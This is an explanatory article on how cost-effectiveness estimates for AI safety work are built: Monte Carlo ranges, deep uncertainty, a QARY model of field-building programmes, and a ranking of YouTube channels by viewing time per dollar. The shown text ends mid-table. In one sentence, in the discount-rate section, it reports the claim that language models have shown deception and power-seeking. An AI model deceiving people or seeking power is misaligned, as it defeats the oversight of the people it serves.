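# Cost-effectiveness estimates for AI safety work under deep uncertainty

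## How a cost-effectiveness model of AI safety work is built

A cost-effectiveness estimate compares the good a project is expected to do with what it costs. Charity evaluators made such estimates familiar in global health, where the result might be a few thousand dollars per death averted. AI safety work is research, training and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Its funders most often aim to reduce existential risk, which is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. A cost-effectiveness estimate for AI safety work might therefore express how much a million dollars of research grants lowers that chance.

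Grantmakers, donors and their advisers make these estimates, as do people deciding whether to work in the field or earn money elsewhere and donate it. Coefficient Giving, the American grantmaker formerly named Open Philanthropy, expects to move about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 from its main partner, the foundation Good Ventures, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Few of the analyses behind such grants are published. A contributor to the forum discussion *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* suggested that this is because the big funders will have money to give either way, and publishing only exposes them to criticism. Many grants have no explicit model behind them. NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, observes that evaluators more often rely on expert intuition and an implicit bar for funding.

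### Why no trial can measure the result

Researchers can test whether mosquito nets save lives by handing them out in randomly chosen villages and comparing deaths there with deaths in villages without them. A similar trial of existential risk reduction would need many worlds, and, as NunoSempere points out, nobody can create several worlds and try a different strategy in each. The effects are also small, which makes them harder to detect. Suppose a programme lowers the risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points), from 10% to 9.99%. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial would need about 140 million worlds in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. There is only one world, where the catastrophe happens once or never, and a year without it looks much the same whether the risk was high or low.

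Even a perfect trial would not settle how to divide credit. If a researcher's breakthrough depended on both a fellowship and a later employer, removing either would have prevented it, but crediting each with the whole breakthrough would count it twice. Shapley values, from game theory, divide the credit by averaging what each party adds over every order in which the parties might have joined. Calculating them requires estimating even more outcomes that can't be observed. NunoSempere suggests a crude substitute, which is to shrink the estimate in proportion to the number of people or steps the result needed.

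Career changes are easier to test than reductions in risk. A fellowship could select randomly among its borderline applicants, or compare those just above its admission bar with those just below, and see who ends up doing safety research. According to NunoSempere, few organisations in the field have run randomised experiments, and most projects are too small to give statistically useful results, though a fellowship could pool several cohorts. Even then, a model would have to estimate how those careers affect risk, because nobody observes that effect.

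### From spending to value

Modellers deal with this by breaking the path from money to risk into links and putting a number on each. For a research fellowship the links look like this:

| Link | Question for the modeller | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Spending to output | How many fellows does $1 million train? | Observed: accounts and enrolment records |
| Output to change in the field | How many extra researchers does that make? | Partly observed: surveys can track careers, but what the fellows would otherwise have done is a judgement |
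| Change in the field to change in risk | How far does an extra researcher lower existential risk? | Judged |
| Change in risk to value | How much good is that reduction? | A population count, which is observed, and a moral view, which is not |

Multiplying the rows of the table gives the good done per dollar. The second row accounts for counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens with a project and what would have happened without it. If 40 of 50 fellows would have become safety researchers anyway, the programme added 10 researchers, and its cost per added researcher is five times its cost per fellow.

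NunoSempere's own model shortens the chain by working from the top down. It treats the AI safety community as a single project and has four inputs:

- people in the community: 300 to 10,000
- cost per person: $70,000 to $150,000 a year
- average career so far: 3 to 7 years
- existential risk that the community has removed: 0.01% to 2%, or 1 to 200 basis points

Multiplying the first three inputs gives what the community has cost. Dividing that by the fourth gives a cost per basis point, which the published estimate puts between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion. NunoSempere prefers this method to modelling one researcher, which requires multiplying the chance that a research agenda is sound by the chance that it averts a catastrophe. That product is too small to grasp intuitively.

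The inputs vary considerably in quality. Anyone can check the cost per person against salaries. The headcount starts from a 2022 tally by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which found the equivalent of 100 to 800 full-time workers. NunoSempere widened that range to allow for growth and for useful research that isn't labelled as AI safety. The estimate of risk reduction is not based on data. NunoSempere felt sure that the true figure was below 50%, then below 20%, 10% and 5%, and settled on 2% as a reasonable upper limit.

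### What the answer counts

A modeller can stop at any link, and the stopping point fixes the unit of the answer.

Some models stop at intermediate outputs, such as papers, trained researchers or minutes of video watched. The Center for AI Safety, for instance, counts years of research weighted for quality and relevance. These units require the least extrapolation from the evidence, but they don't show whether the output lowers the risk or how to compare one kind of output with another. A donor choosing between a fellowship and a policy group still has to decide how many briefings to ministers are worth one trained researcher, even though the unit was meant to avoid that kind of judgement.

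Extending the model one link further gives an answer in basis points of existential risk, so a fellowship and a policy group can be compared on the same scale. Basis points measure absolute changes. A programme that lowers the risk from 10% to 9% has removed 100 basis points, which is a relative reduction of 10%. A figure in basis points doesn't specify the period the risk covers or which outcomes count. NunoSempere considers only extinction, for simplicity, while other definitions include a permanent global dictatorship. The figure also excludes the benefit of preventing harms that fall short of existential ones.

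The longest chains end in lives or healthy life-years, which allow AI safety work to be compared with malaria nets. In a world of 8 billion people, reducing extinction risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) averts 800,000 deaths in expectation. Some economists then convert lives into money. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* starts from the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value an existing life. Removing a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. That sum covers only people alive now. A modeller who also counts future generations multiplies the answer by the number of people those generations might include, and this moral premise can change the result more than any empirical input. For this reason, Hurford, Mecrow and Beard, in a review of how charity evaluators handle uncertainty, recommend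 rerunning an estimate under different moral values. They also report a complaint from the evaluator GiveWell that figures in healthy life-years are often given as single numbers, with no indication of their uncertainty.

A donor choosing among existential-risk projects wants to know how much it costs to reduce the risk by another basis point, whatever that reduction is worth. A high value per basis point does not justify a high price. NunoSempere suspects that confusing the two has led people to overvalue many projects.

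### Running the numbers many times

Most of the inputs are ranges, but ordinary spreadsheet arithmetic works on single numbers. *Guesstimate*, the post that launched an estimation program of that name, says that people who make such estimates often have several uncertain inputs but rarely calculate how uncertain the output is. Monte Carlo simulation does that calculation by repeated random sampling. The method dates from the 1940s, and the US Environmental Protection Agency accepted it for its own risk assessments in *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997). For a model that multiplies three inputs, it works as follows.

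1. Write down the formula, here A × B × C.
2. Give each input a range and a shape, for example "90% sure that it lies between 1 and 10, log-normal".
3. Let the computer draw one value for each input at random (2, 7 and 3, say) and multiply them. The result is 42.
4. Repeat the draw and the multiplication thousands of times.
5. Sort the results. With 5,000 of them, the 250th and the 4,750th mark the ends of a 90% range, the middle one is the median, and their average is the mean.

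The range in step 2 is a subjective interval based on what the modeller believes, though these models usually label it a confidence interval. EPA describes the underlying idea as the Bayesian view of probability, in which probability is a person's degree of belief given what they know, rather than the frequency of an event over a long run of identical trials.

The shape of an input's distribution matters as much as its ends. Guesstimate's *Input Types* describes three ways to read "1 to 10". A uniform distribution makes every value between the ends equally likely and excludes everything outside. A normal distribution centres on 5.5 and falls off equally on both sides, which leaves about a 2% chance of a value below zero, impossible for a headcount. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value is normally distributed, never goes below zero and has a long right tail. Its median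 is the geometric mean of the ends, about 3.2 here. Vivarium Research's *Statistics Distributions of Uncertainty* recommends considering a log-normal for positive quantities with no upper limit when the best guess is near that geometric mean. Many of the quantities that AI safety models multiply fit this description.

Modelers often use three tools. Google Sheets handles the plain arithmetic, and Google Workspace lists an add-on, Simulate, that runs Monte Carlo simulations on a sheet's inputs. Guesstimate, made by Ozzie Gooen, is a web application that resembles a spreadsheet but accepts a range in any cell. Guesstimate's *Monte Carlo Simulations* gives the number of draws as 5,000 per expression. Squiggle, from the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, is a small programming language for the same purpose, suited to models too large to manage easily in a spreadsheet. A user can type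 "300 to 10000" and use the result like any other number.

### Width, median and mean

People without these tools tend to enter one average per input, or to multiply all the worst cases together and then all the best cases. FlowingData's *An uncertain spreadsheet for estimates* (2016) calls both approaches "quite incorrect". Animal Charity Evaluators has published calculators of the second type, with pessimistic, realistic and optimistic columns. Hurford and colleagues report the objection that this method makes the pessimistic and optimistic columns too extreme.

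Logarithms show how much too extreme. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, and when independent quantities add, so do their variances. For log-normal inputs the width of a 90% range, measured on a logarithmic scale, is a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. So if the top of each input's range is R₁, R₂, R₃ times the bottom, the factor R for the product follows from

(log R)² = (log R₁)² + (log R₂)² + (log R₃)².

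Division obeys the same rule, because subtracting an independent quantity adds its variance too.

If three independent, lognormal inputs each have a 90% range of 1 to 10, their product has a 90% range of about 4.3 to 232. Each input's range has a width of 1 on a base-10 log scale, so the product's range has a width of √3, or about 1.73, which is a factor of about 54. Multiplying the extremes instead gives a range of 1 to 1,000, which is much too wide because it holds about 99.6% of the simulated results. All three inputs fall at or below the bottom of their ranges in only one draw out of 8,000.

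The rule also shows where a model's uncertainty comes from. NunoSempere's four inputs span factors of about 33, 2.1, 2.3 and 200. If all four were log-normal, the answer would span a factor of about 640, close to the published range's factor of about 690. Multiplying the extremes together would give a factor of 33,000. The risk reduction supplies two thirds of the variance and the headcount nearly all the rest. Cost per person and length of career, the two inputs that could be measured from ordinary records, contribute about 3% between them, so perfect data on both would barely narrow the answer.

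A product of independent log-normal inputs is always at least as wide as its widest input, but narrower than the range found by multiplying all the low ends together and all the high ends together. NunoSempere tells would-be modellers not to worry much about wide inputs because multiplying many wide distributions often produces narrower ones, which is true only in comparison with that range.

The combined range can be much wider if the inputs are correlated, and EPA accepts an analysis only if it discusses any moderate or strong correlations. If the logarithms of each pair of inputs have a correlation of 0.5, the factor of 54 grows to about 280, and with perfect correlation it returns to 1,000. Correlation is plausible here because someone who thinks that current research is relevant to future AI systems will probably also think that an extra researcher makes more difference.

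When a result is skewed, its median and mean can be far apart. In the example the median is about 32 and the mean about 66, because a draw can fall below the median by 32 at most but can exceed it by hundreds. Only about 27% of draws beat the mean. The mean is still the relevant figure for a donor who wants to do the most expected good, since the rare large results account for much of the value. FlowingData is a little too critical of multiplying averages. For independent inputs, the product of the means is the correct mean, although it omits the spread. The more common mistake is to enter a middling guess for each input, which gives 32, and treat that as the expected value.

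In NunoSempere's results, the median cost is $27 million per basis point and the mean is $94 billion. The gap probably comes from the shape of the risk input. NunoSempere recommends beta distributions for quantities between 0 and 1, and a beta distribution with a 90% range from 0.01% to 2% puts many draws very close to zero. Dividing by these draws produces enormous costs. With that shape, the mean is not finite, so the average a simulation reports depends on how close to zero its smallest draws happen to fall.

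With the same inputs, the model's mean cost is $94 billion per basis point, but its mean benefit is 0.136 basis points per million dollars, which works out at $7.4 million per basis point. A donor with a fixed budget needs the mean benefit per dollar. The median is $27 million per basis point whichever ratio is used.

### Deep uncertainty

Everything so far takes the formula as given. The EPA separates uncertainty about a model's parameters from uncertainty about the model itself and about the scenario it describes. Drawing inputs from ranges deals only with the parameters. Policy analysts call the harder situation deep uncertainty. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study for the research organisation RAND, defines this as a condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of three things: the right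 model of how the main forces relate, the probability distributions of its inputs, and the value of the possible outcomes. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* still uses nearly the same definition.

AI safety meets all three parts of the definition. Researchers disagree about how an AI catastrophe would come about, and so about which work would prevent it. They also disagree about the value of people who do not yet exist. The distributions are in doubt too. SoGive, the charity-analysis group that commissioned NunoSempere's work some years before it appeared on the forum, wrote in an editor's note that it suspected all four inputs were off. It thought the risk reduction and the cost per person might be too low, and the headcount and career length might be too high.

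The RAND method for dealing with deep uncertainty runs hundreds to millions of scenarios. It looks for a strategy that does reasonably well in most of them by the standards of people with different values, and that can change as new information arrives, rather than for the best option under one forecast. Cost-effectiveness modellers mostly write down their own probabilities and calculate with them instead, which produces a number that a donor can compare with other numbers. NunoSempere acknowledges that other people may see no reason to accept the inputs, and that a modeller who takes the modelling far enough may stop believing the result too.

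## The Center for AI Safety's model of research years per dollar

In July 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a cost-effectiveness model of field-building programmes, which bring people into AI safety or steer existing researchers towards it. The organisation had commissioned the model to help it choose among such programmes, several of them its own. The model measures benefits only as research output, in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs).

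The model is now mainly of historical interest. Its figures date from 2023, and there seems to be no later version. In April 2024, the Centre for Effective Altruism linked to the model's student estimates in a post seeking a co-founder for a spin-off to support AI safety groups, but the link doesn't show that the estimates influenced anyone. One reader asked whether the results had changed the organisation's programmes and whether it still relied on the method, but no answer appears under the question. At least one large funder uses other evidence to argue for field-building. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of Coefficient Giving's staff, cites surveys and many conversations with people working on AI risk.

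### What counts as one QARY

One QARY is 2,000 hours of research done today by a research scientist of average ability at the peak of their productivity. The topic must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make AI models withstand inputs designed to fool them. Any other research gets a weight for each way it differs from this standard, and the weights are multiplied together.

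| Factor | What counts as 1 | Examples of other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Type of researcher | Research scientist | Professor 10; engineer or PhD student 0.1 |
| Ability | Average machine-learning researcher | Unusually productive researcher 10 |
| Relevance of topic | Adversarial robustness | Trojans (hidden behaviour planted in a model) 10; power aversion (keeping AI systems from seeking power) 100; topics of little relevance 0 or 0.1 |
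| Productivity | Career peak | Midway through a PhD, about 0.5 |
| Date | Today | A year from now, 0.8 |
| Staying in AI | Certain to stay | The probability that the person still works in AI |

The first three weights are exchange rates. A relevance of 10 for trojans means that the authors would give up ten hours of work on adversarial robustness for one otherwise similar hour on trojans. To get the QARYs for one participant, the model multiplies the weights at each moment and adds up the products over 60 years:

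QARYs per participant = ∫₀⁶⁰ (research labour × type × ability × relevance × productivity × date × staying) dt

A programme's benefit is its counterfactual impact in QARYs, summed over all participants. Dividing this benefit by the programme's expected cost gives QARYs per $1 million.

The Center for AI Safety preferred QARYs to basis points of existential risk because they don't require strong assumptions about how research turns into safety. The components of a QARY are easier to estimate from data, since an organiser can count participants and look up what they later work on. Organisers can also influence those components directly and see the results sooner.

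The relevance weight is the exception, because no record shows that an hour of research on trojans is worth ten hours on adversarial robustness. Anyone who says so must already have a view about which research prevents catastrophes. The weight therefore reintroduces some of the judgement the authors hoped to avoid. They concede that it is contentious, and that two plausible views of it could lead to estimates of a programme's benefit that differ by a factor of 1,000.

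### From students to research years

The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* begins with a hypothetical programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist who works for 58 years on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant. With every other weight set to 1, each student yields an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). Ten students yield 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million.

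The Center for AI Safety then replaces these simple assumptions with its estimates for real programmes, a few at a time. One programme connects undergraduates with research opportunities in machine-learning safety and pays them stipends. Its budget is $50,000, and the first line of the results implies about 24 students at roughly $2,000 each.

| Assumptions in the stipend estimate | QARYs | QARYs per $1M |
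|---|---|---|
| Actual cost and number of students, 1.16 QARYs each | 28 | 560 |
| Plus career prospects and type of researcher | 130 | 2,600 |
| Plus ability and relevance of topic | 900 | 18,000 |
| Plus productivity, leaving AI and discounting for time | 17 | 340 |

The career step replaces the flat 2% chance with estimates of how likely a student is to pursue safety work seriously, enter a top PhD programme and get a post at a well-known research institution. Professors count ten times as much as scientists, so a 5% chance of a professorship adds as much as a 50% chance of a scientist's job. In the next step, the students have about average ability, so the sevenfold rise comes almost entirely from the topics they are expected to choose.

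The last step divides the result by about 50, because most of the research is years away. For the other student programmes, the divisor ranges from about 20 (a university group that includes PhD students) to about 70 (a fellowship for high-school pupils).

### The results

The Atlas Fellowship, the high-school programme, lasts ten days and teaches rationality with some AI safety. The ML safety course was the Center's own summer course for undergraduates, which it had already discontinued. The student group is a composite of real groups at top universities. The Trojan Detection Challenge was a prize competition, and the workshop and social took place at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The model also includes two ways of funding researchers directly and two variations on existing events for comparison.

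| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| ML safety course | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Funding a PhD student for five years (baseline) | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Funding a scientist for one year (baseline) | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
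| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Cheaper workshop (hypothetical) | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
| Power-aversion prize (hypothetical) | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The social's estimated cost-effectiveness is about 6,000 times that of the Atlas Fellowship, at $35 per QARY compared with about $210,000. Most of that gap comes from cost. Atlas cost some 1,700 times as much as the social, while the social's estimated benefit is only 3.5 times that of Atlas.

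Atlas had aims beyond technical safety research, but the model does not count progress towards them. Atlas's organisers were too busy to discuss the inputs. The Center for AI Safety tried to compensate by leaning towards optimism, so harsh assumptions about what the fellows would go on to do probably do not explain the low score. The Center's own course came second to last because the Center estimated that it hardly changed what students later worked on.

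The relevance weight can greatly change a program's estimated benefit. The power-aversion prize differs from the Trojan Detection Challenge only in having $15,000 less prize money and a topic rated 100 for relevance instead of 10. Its estimated benefit is 490 QARYs, compared with 26 for the challenge.

### The $5,200 social

Readers can recalculate the social's score from published numbers. The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) gives the result at each stage, and a commenter who went through the code supplied two of the inputs.

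1. The model has about 310 people attending on average. The organisers' rough estimate of attendance counted anyone who stayed for more than five minutes.
2. Many of them are professors, so they count as about 670 research scientists.
3. The social raises the average relevance of their research from 0.206 to 0.2574, a gain of about 0.051.
4. Over 60 years that comes to 670 × 0.051 × 60, or about 2,100 QARYs.
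5. Productivity, departures from AI and discounting reduce this by a factor of 14, to 150.
6. Dividing by $5,200 gives 29,000 QARYs per $1 million.

The benefit is nearly half a research year per attendee. The reader found this surprising for a social event and asked whether the authors knew of an especially valuable collaboration that had begun there. The reader also noted that the code divides the gain among 400 attendees, although its attendance figures average 312. Correcting that would change the answer by 30% at most, which hardly matters in a table whose values span a 6,000-fold range.

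The size of the gain matters far more. It comes from one line of code, which computes (0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 100) ÷ 400. The model calculates relevance as an average over the topics that participants pursue, so the line more likely means that, out of 400 people, a fifth of a person moves to work rated 100 and another fifth to work rated 3. The reader instead took it to mean that about 100 people each gained 0.2 QARYs. If the first reading is right, 97% of the social's benefit comes from a one-in-five chance that a single attendee takes up a top-rated topic and stays with it. That isn't an absurd hope for a room full of professors, but nobody measured it. Without that chance, the social would score about 850.

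The social ranks first because it cost only about $15 per participant, compared with $200 for the workshop and $300 for the Trojan Detection Challenge, while the Center for AI Safety assumed that all three had broadly similar effects on participants' later research. If the social had cost as much as the workshop and still achieved 150 QARYs, it would have scored about 1,400, less than half the workshop's figure. The small budget also leaves little room for higher costs. Only $2,600 of it varied with attendance, and in the Center's own tests a rise in labour costs could leave no money to support any participants.

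The social's figure of 29,000 QARYs per $1 million is a rate at a budget of about $5,000. Giving the organisers $1 million would not buy that many, as the authors expected socials to scale much less well than workshops or prizes. With a sizeable budget, they would probably have run several programmes at once.

Even so, the social beats direct funding by a wide margin. Its assumed effect would have to be about 170 times smaller for it to be only as cost-effective as paying a scientist for a year. That margin would be reassuring if the effect were known to within a factor of ten or so, but the Center estimated it by asking people involved in running the programmes what participants worked on before and how that might have changed. It calls this "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter" and recommends comparing participants' research records before and after with those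 of a control group. The top entry in such a table is also the most likely to be overestimated.

### Research now or research later

Students about to enter their third undergraduate year would finish a PhD about eight years later. The value of their work depends on the research discount rate, the percentage by which a research year loses value for each year it is delayed. The Center for AI Safety set this rate at 20%, so a year of research eight years from now is worth 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, times as much as a year of research today.

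| Value of research a year later | Research years in eight years' time that equal one today |
|---|---|
| 30% less | 17 |
| 20% less (the default) | 6 |
| The same | 1 |
| 20% more | 0.23 |

Between the default and the bottom row, the relative value of a student's post-PhD research changes by a factor of 26.

The Center for AI Safety defends the 20% discount rate by arguing that machine learning research topics often grow exponentially at first, so an early researcher influences many later ones. It thinks that if interpretability, the study of the inner workings of AI models, had begun a year earlier, the field might now have 20% more researchers. It would also accept a rate of 30%, and says the rate should be higher if powerful AI arrives sooner. The argument is plausible for founding a subfield, but the model applies the same discount to everyone, including people who join a topic long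 after its early growth.

The opposite view is that the most useful safety work must wait for more advanced AI models and better concepts. The Center for AI Safety replies that language models already showed forms of deception and power-seeking, so studying them could help researchers understand later models. It also expects benchmarks and tests of dangerous capabilities to remain useful even if the technology changes. It agrees that some topics will become more relevant as systems advance, but not by enough to cancel the advantage of starting early.

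A higher discount rate favours programmes for professionals, whose research changes at once, and a lower rate favours programmes for students. The three professional programmes keep the same order at every rate tested, but undergraduate stipends move to the top of the whole list at very low rates. The Trojan Detection Challenge leads the stipends by only 390 to 340, so a slightly lower rate would reverse the two.

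The social is harder for the stipends to overtake. It leads them by 22 to 1 before any adjustment for time, productivity or departures from AI, and by 85 to 1 afterwards. The stipends would probably rank higher only with a negative discount rate, which means valuing later research more than earlier research.

Among the four student programmes, high discount rates favour the student group, because its PhD students will do research soon, and disadvantage Atlas, because its participants are the youngest. The Center for AI Safety found that the student group ranked first at very high rates and joint last at very low ones.

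### Baselines, ability and work outside research

In the model's two baselines, paying one scientist for one year yields 84 QARYs, and paying a PhD student for five years yields 8.7. These figures puzzled readers, one of whom expected far less and wondered whether they included knock-on effects such as mentoring.

The authors replied that the figures come from the weights. Both baselines assume a researcher of ten times average ability who switches from an irrelevant topic to trojans, which has a relevance of 10. Each year is therefore worth 100 before adjustments, and a little discounting and lost productivity reduce the scientist's year to 84. For the PhD student, the authors gave a rough calculation of 100 × 0.5 (productivity) × 0.1 (being a student) × 5 (years) × 0.5 (discounting) = 12.5. More exact inputs give about 8.7.

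The reply explains the arithmetic but not whether a funder can reliably pick people who are ten times as able as the average. If funders can't, direct funding is worse than the table shows. The scientist baseline would score 17 instead of 170 at average ability, so the assumption makes the field-building programmes look less impressive by comparison.

Another reader couldn't find the ability figures. Every ability setting in the parameter files was one, and so was the average ability that the code printed for each model. The reader asked where the tenfold figure came from, and no reply appears. The Center for AI Safety says it used a setting of one for professional programmes, but that setting doesn't match the published description of the baselines or of the student programmes, where average ability runs from 0.9 for the ML safety course to 1.5 for PhD students in the student group. The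 tenfold figure may enter elsewhere in the code, since the authors' explanation of the 84 depends on it.

A third reader wanted to know which inputs rested on evidence from the programmes and which on the organisation's own views. The posts answer this only in general terms. The Center for AI Safety says most assumptions came "second-hand following a short moment of thought", and that it then adjusted them for consistency and for differences of opinion between its staff and outside practitioners. When it changed the less contentious inputs substantially, the results for the student programmes mostly moved by less than a factor of three. The exception was the student group, whose result is sensitive to how much a PhD student counts relative to a scientist.

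The Center for AI Safety considers the model's most serious limitation to be that it counts only research. The work of politicians, lobbyists and military leaders is worth zero QARYs, so a programme that turned a promising researcher into an excellent government adviser would show a loss. The Center suggests setting a fixed exchange rate between QARYs and other goods, or extending the model to later outcomes such as highly cited papers or basis points of existential risk.

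### AI Safety Camp's cost per new researcher

Arb Research, a consultancy, took a simpler approach to a similar question. Holton and Yagudin estimated how many participants in AI Safety Camp became safety researchers who would otherwise never have joined the field. The camp puts people interested in AI safety into small teams that work with a research mentor for a few weeks. Its organisers paid Arb $10,000 for the assessment, and Arb's directors, including Yagudin, are former participants. Holton investigated independently, though the directors and the organisers could comment before publication.

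The evidence comes from career records and a survey. Of 101 participants in three online camps, 21 had no publications on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one afterwards, not counting their camp project. After excluding people with earlier research experience in related fields, Holton found eight, or 7.9%, who had plausibly changed careers. In the survey, four of 24 respondents called the camp pivotal in getting them to start. That is 17% of respondents, but 1.6% of all 249 participants if no non-respondents had changed careers.

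Holton settled on a conversion rate of 5% to 10%, with 70% confidence. Sampling error alone, with eight cases out of 101, produces a 70% range of about 5.5% to 11%. Holton's range therefore makes almost no allowance for the possibility that some of the eight would have entered the field anyway, which is the hardest part to judge.

The organisers proposed to spend $60,000 to $300,000 a year on about 100 participants. The headline figures are $12,000 per new researcher, which combines the low cost with the low rate, and $30,000, which combines the high cost with the high rate. The assessment's full range is $6,000 to $60,000. At the survey's floor of 1.6%, the cost would be about $38,000 to $190,000.

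For comparison, Holton and Yagudin found that grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that supports AI safety work, paid about $53,000 for a year of training and about $80,000 for a year of an established researcher's work. They did not assess the quality of the new researchers' work, and they assumed that more safety research is good. Counting only new entrants also leaves out the benefit of helping people join sooner than they otherwise would have. MATS, a more selective training programme, commented that much of its benefit comes from this. QARYs do include this benefit, because they discount later research.

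After a reader pointed out the Center for AI Safety's model, Holton tried converting a cost per new researcher into QARYs. If a new researcher costs $30,000 and then does ten quality-adjusted, time-discounted years of research, $1 million buys 333 QARYs. He thought this was similar to the Center's estimate for its ML safety course, but it is about 17 times the 19 listed for that course in the table. The closest entry is undergraduate stipends, at 340.

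The conversion was also too generous. Another commenter noted that at a 20% discount rate even an endless career adds up to only five present-day years, and that an engineer counts as a tenth of a scientist. Holton then cut the ten years to 4.5 and assumed that only half the new researchers become scientists, which lowered the estimate to about 75 QARYs per $1 million. He added that a three-year delay before they start would halve that to about 38.

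The same assumptions give 19 to 190 over the assessment's full cost range. The comparison with the ML safety course is roughly right at the expensive end of that range, though the two figures still measure slightly different things. Holton's conversion in effect gives every topic a relevance of 1. If the camp's new researchers work on topics that the Center rates at 10, the range becomes 190 to 1,900.

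## The ranking of AI safety video channels by viewing time per dollar

The Center for AI Safety had to guess how students would spend the next 60 years. Viewing time is easier to measure because YouTube records it. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025) ranked ten channels by minutes of attention per dollar. They offered the study as early work towards a "GiveWell for AI safety", with spreadsheets that anyone could check and change. Chen works for Manifund, a funding platform that had backed several AI safety videos, and he wrote in the newsletter version of the study that he wanted better estimates of what such funding achieved.

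The authors planned to analyze podcasts, books, policy work and research next. In April 2026, Chen said in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* that Manifund had no further analyses in the pipeline.

### Counting minutes and dollars

The study's formula has six factors:

quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity of message × alignment of message

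The first three give unweighted viewer minutes, which can be measured, while the last three are weights the rater chooses. Dividing the result by cost gives a score per dollar.

Abramovitch wrote a script to fetch the views and length of every video on a channel. YouTube doesn't publish how much of each video people watch, so he assumed 33%, based on conversations with creators, and used creators' own records when they sent them. Michaël Trazzi, who runs two of the ranked channels, objected that 33% is too high for podcasts. His most-viewed podcasts average 12%, compared with about 40% for a good 12-minute video.

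Costs took more guesswork. Abramovitch counted unpaid work at the salary the creator could have earned, and subtracted income from advertising and sponsors.

| Channel | Cost used | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| AI in Context | $126,000 | 80,000 Hours, which makes it: $50,750 of spending plus staff time |
| AI Species | $200,000 | Its creator, Drew Spartz: half spending, half a year of his time |
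| Rational Animations | $4,395,132 | The channel, after a first estimate of about $3.5 million from public grants |
| Cognitive Revolution | $250,000 | Partly estimated: $750,000 of costs less $500,000 of revenue |
| Robert Miles | $1 million | Estimated |

Because the formula subtracts revenue from costs, a channel that earns more scores higher even with the same viewers. If Cognitive Revolution, an interview podcast, had earned $700,000 instead of $500,000, its net cost would have fallen from $250,000 to $50,000 and its score would have been five times as high. At $750,000, the score would have been infinite. Abramovitch admits that this case "somewhat breaks" his formula.

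### One channel worked through

Robert Miles has made explanatory videos about AI safety for about ten years. His score comes from four steps.

1. Views × length × 33% gives about 31.6 million viewer minutes.
2. A website that tracks donations listed about $300,000 in grants to Miles over three years. Abramovitch rounded that to $100,000 a year and multiplied by ten, for $1 million.
3. Dividing gives about 32 viewer minutes per dollar.
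4. The audience weight is 12 and the other two are in effect 1, so the result is about 380 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar.

Miles then posted his own figures in the comments. His channel's records showed 46.4 million minutes of viewing time, and he put his total funding at only about $300,000. He also wanted credit for an estimated 97 million minutes on Computerphile, a computing channel that other people run. Together, that works out to about 480 minutes per dollar before any weighting.

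Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include pay Miles had given up while funding himself. That seems fair, and Miles's version also counts Computerphile's viewers without Computerphile's costs. But the two figures, 32 and 480, differ by a factor of 15, and the whole difference comes from the half of the formula that is supposed to be measured.

### The three weights

Audience quality is 1 for a person picked at random from the world and rises with a viewer's influence, money or talent. Abramovitch expects most values to fall between 1 and 10, though an audience of only the US president might rate a billion.

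Fidelity covers how well a video gets its message across and how important that message is. Raters score it relative to an average Robert Miles video, which gets a 1. If a rater thinks two minutes of another video are worth one minute of the Miles video, the other video scores 0.5.

Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and depends on what the rater most wants people to hear. A video urging faster AI development could score −1, so every minute watched would count as a loss. Since fidelity already includes the importance of the message, a rater could easily mark a video down twice for the same fault.

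Miles got his 12 because, when Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety creators they watched, everyone named him first. Three people told Abramovitch that they worked in the field because of Miles's videos. Trazzi replied that Miles comes to mind first because he started first. Abramovitch also met most of the 50 around Mox, a San Francisco venue, or at a local social event, so they are a poor sample of any creator's audience.

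Trazzi also objected to his weights. The study gave his YouTube channel, The Inside View, a combined weight of 0.2 and his TikTok account 0.1. He proposed 2.7 and 1.0, citing his advertising rates and the age and location of his TikTok viewers. He had first proposed a higher weight for TikTok, but halved his fidelity score for the clips after the researcher Neel Nanda objected. Abramovitch kept the original weights but said that people should enter their own.

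The judged weights range from 0.1 to 12, a factor of 120, while the unweighted scores differ by a factor of about 20. The weights can therefore affect a channel's final score more than the measured data can.

### Before and after weighting

In the comments on Abramovitch and Chen's study, Michael Dickens recalculated the ranking by views per dollar. He also took the geometric mean of views and minutes, each measured relative to the average channel. The minutes below are approximate, back-calculated from his indices and the published figures for Miles and the TikTok account.

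| Channel | Viewer minutes per $ | Views per $ | Dickens's combined index |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in Context | 360 | 36 | 1.55 |
| AI Species | 350 | 35 | 1.52 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 245 | 23 | 1.02 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 175 | 35 | 1.06 |
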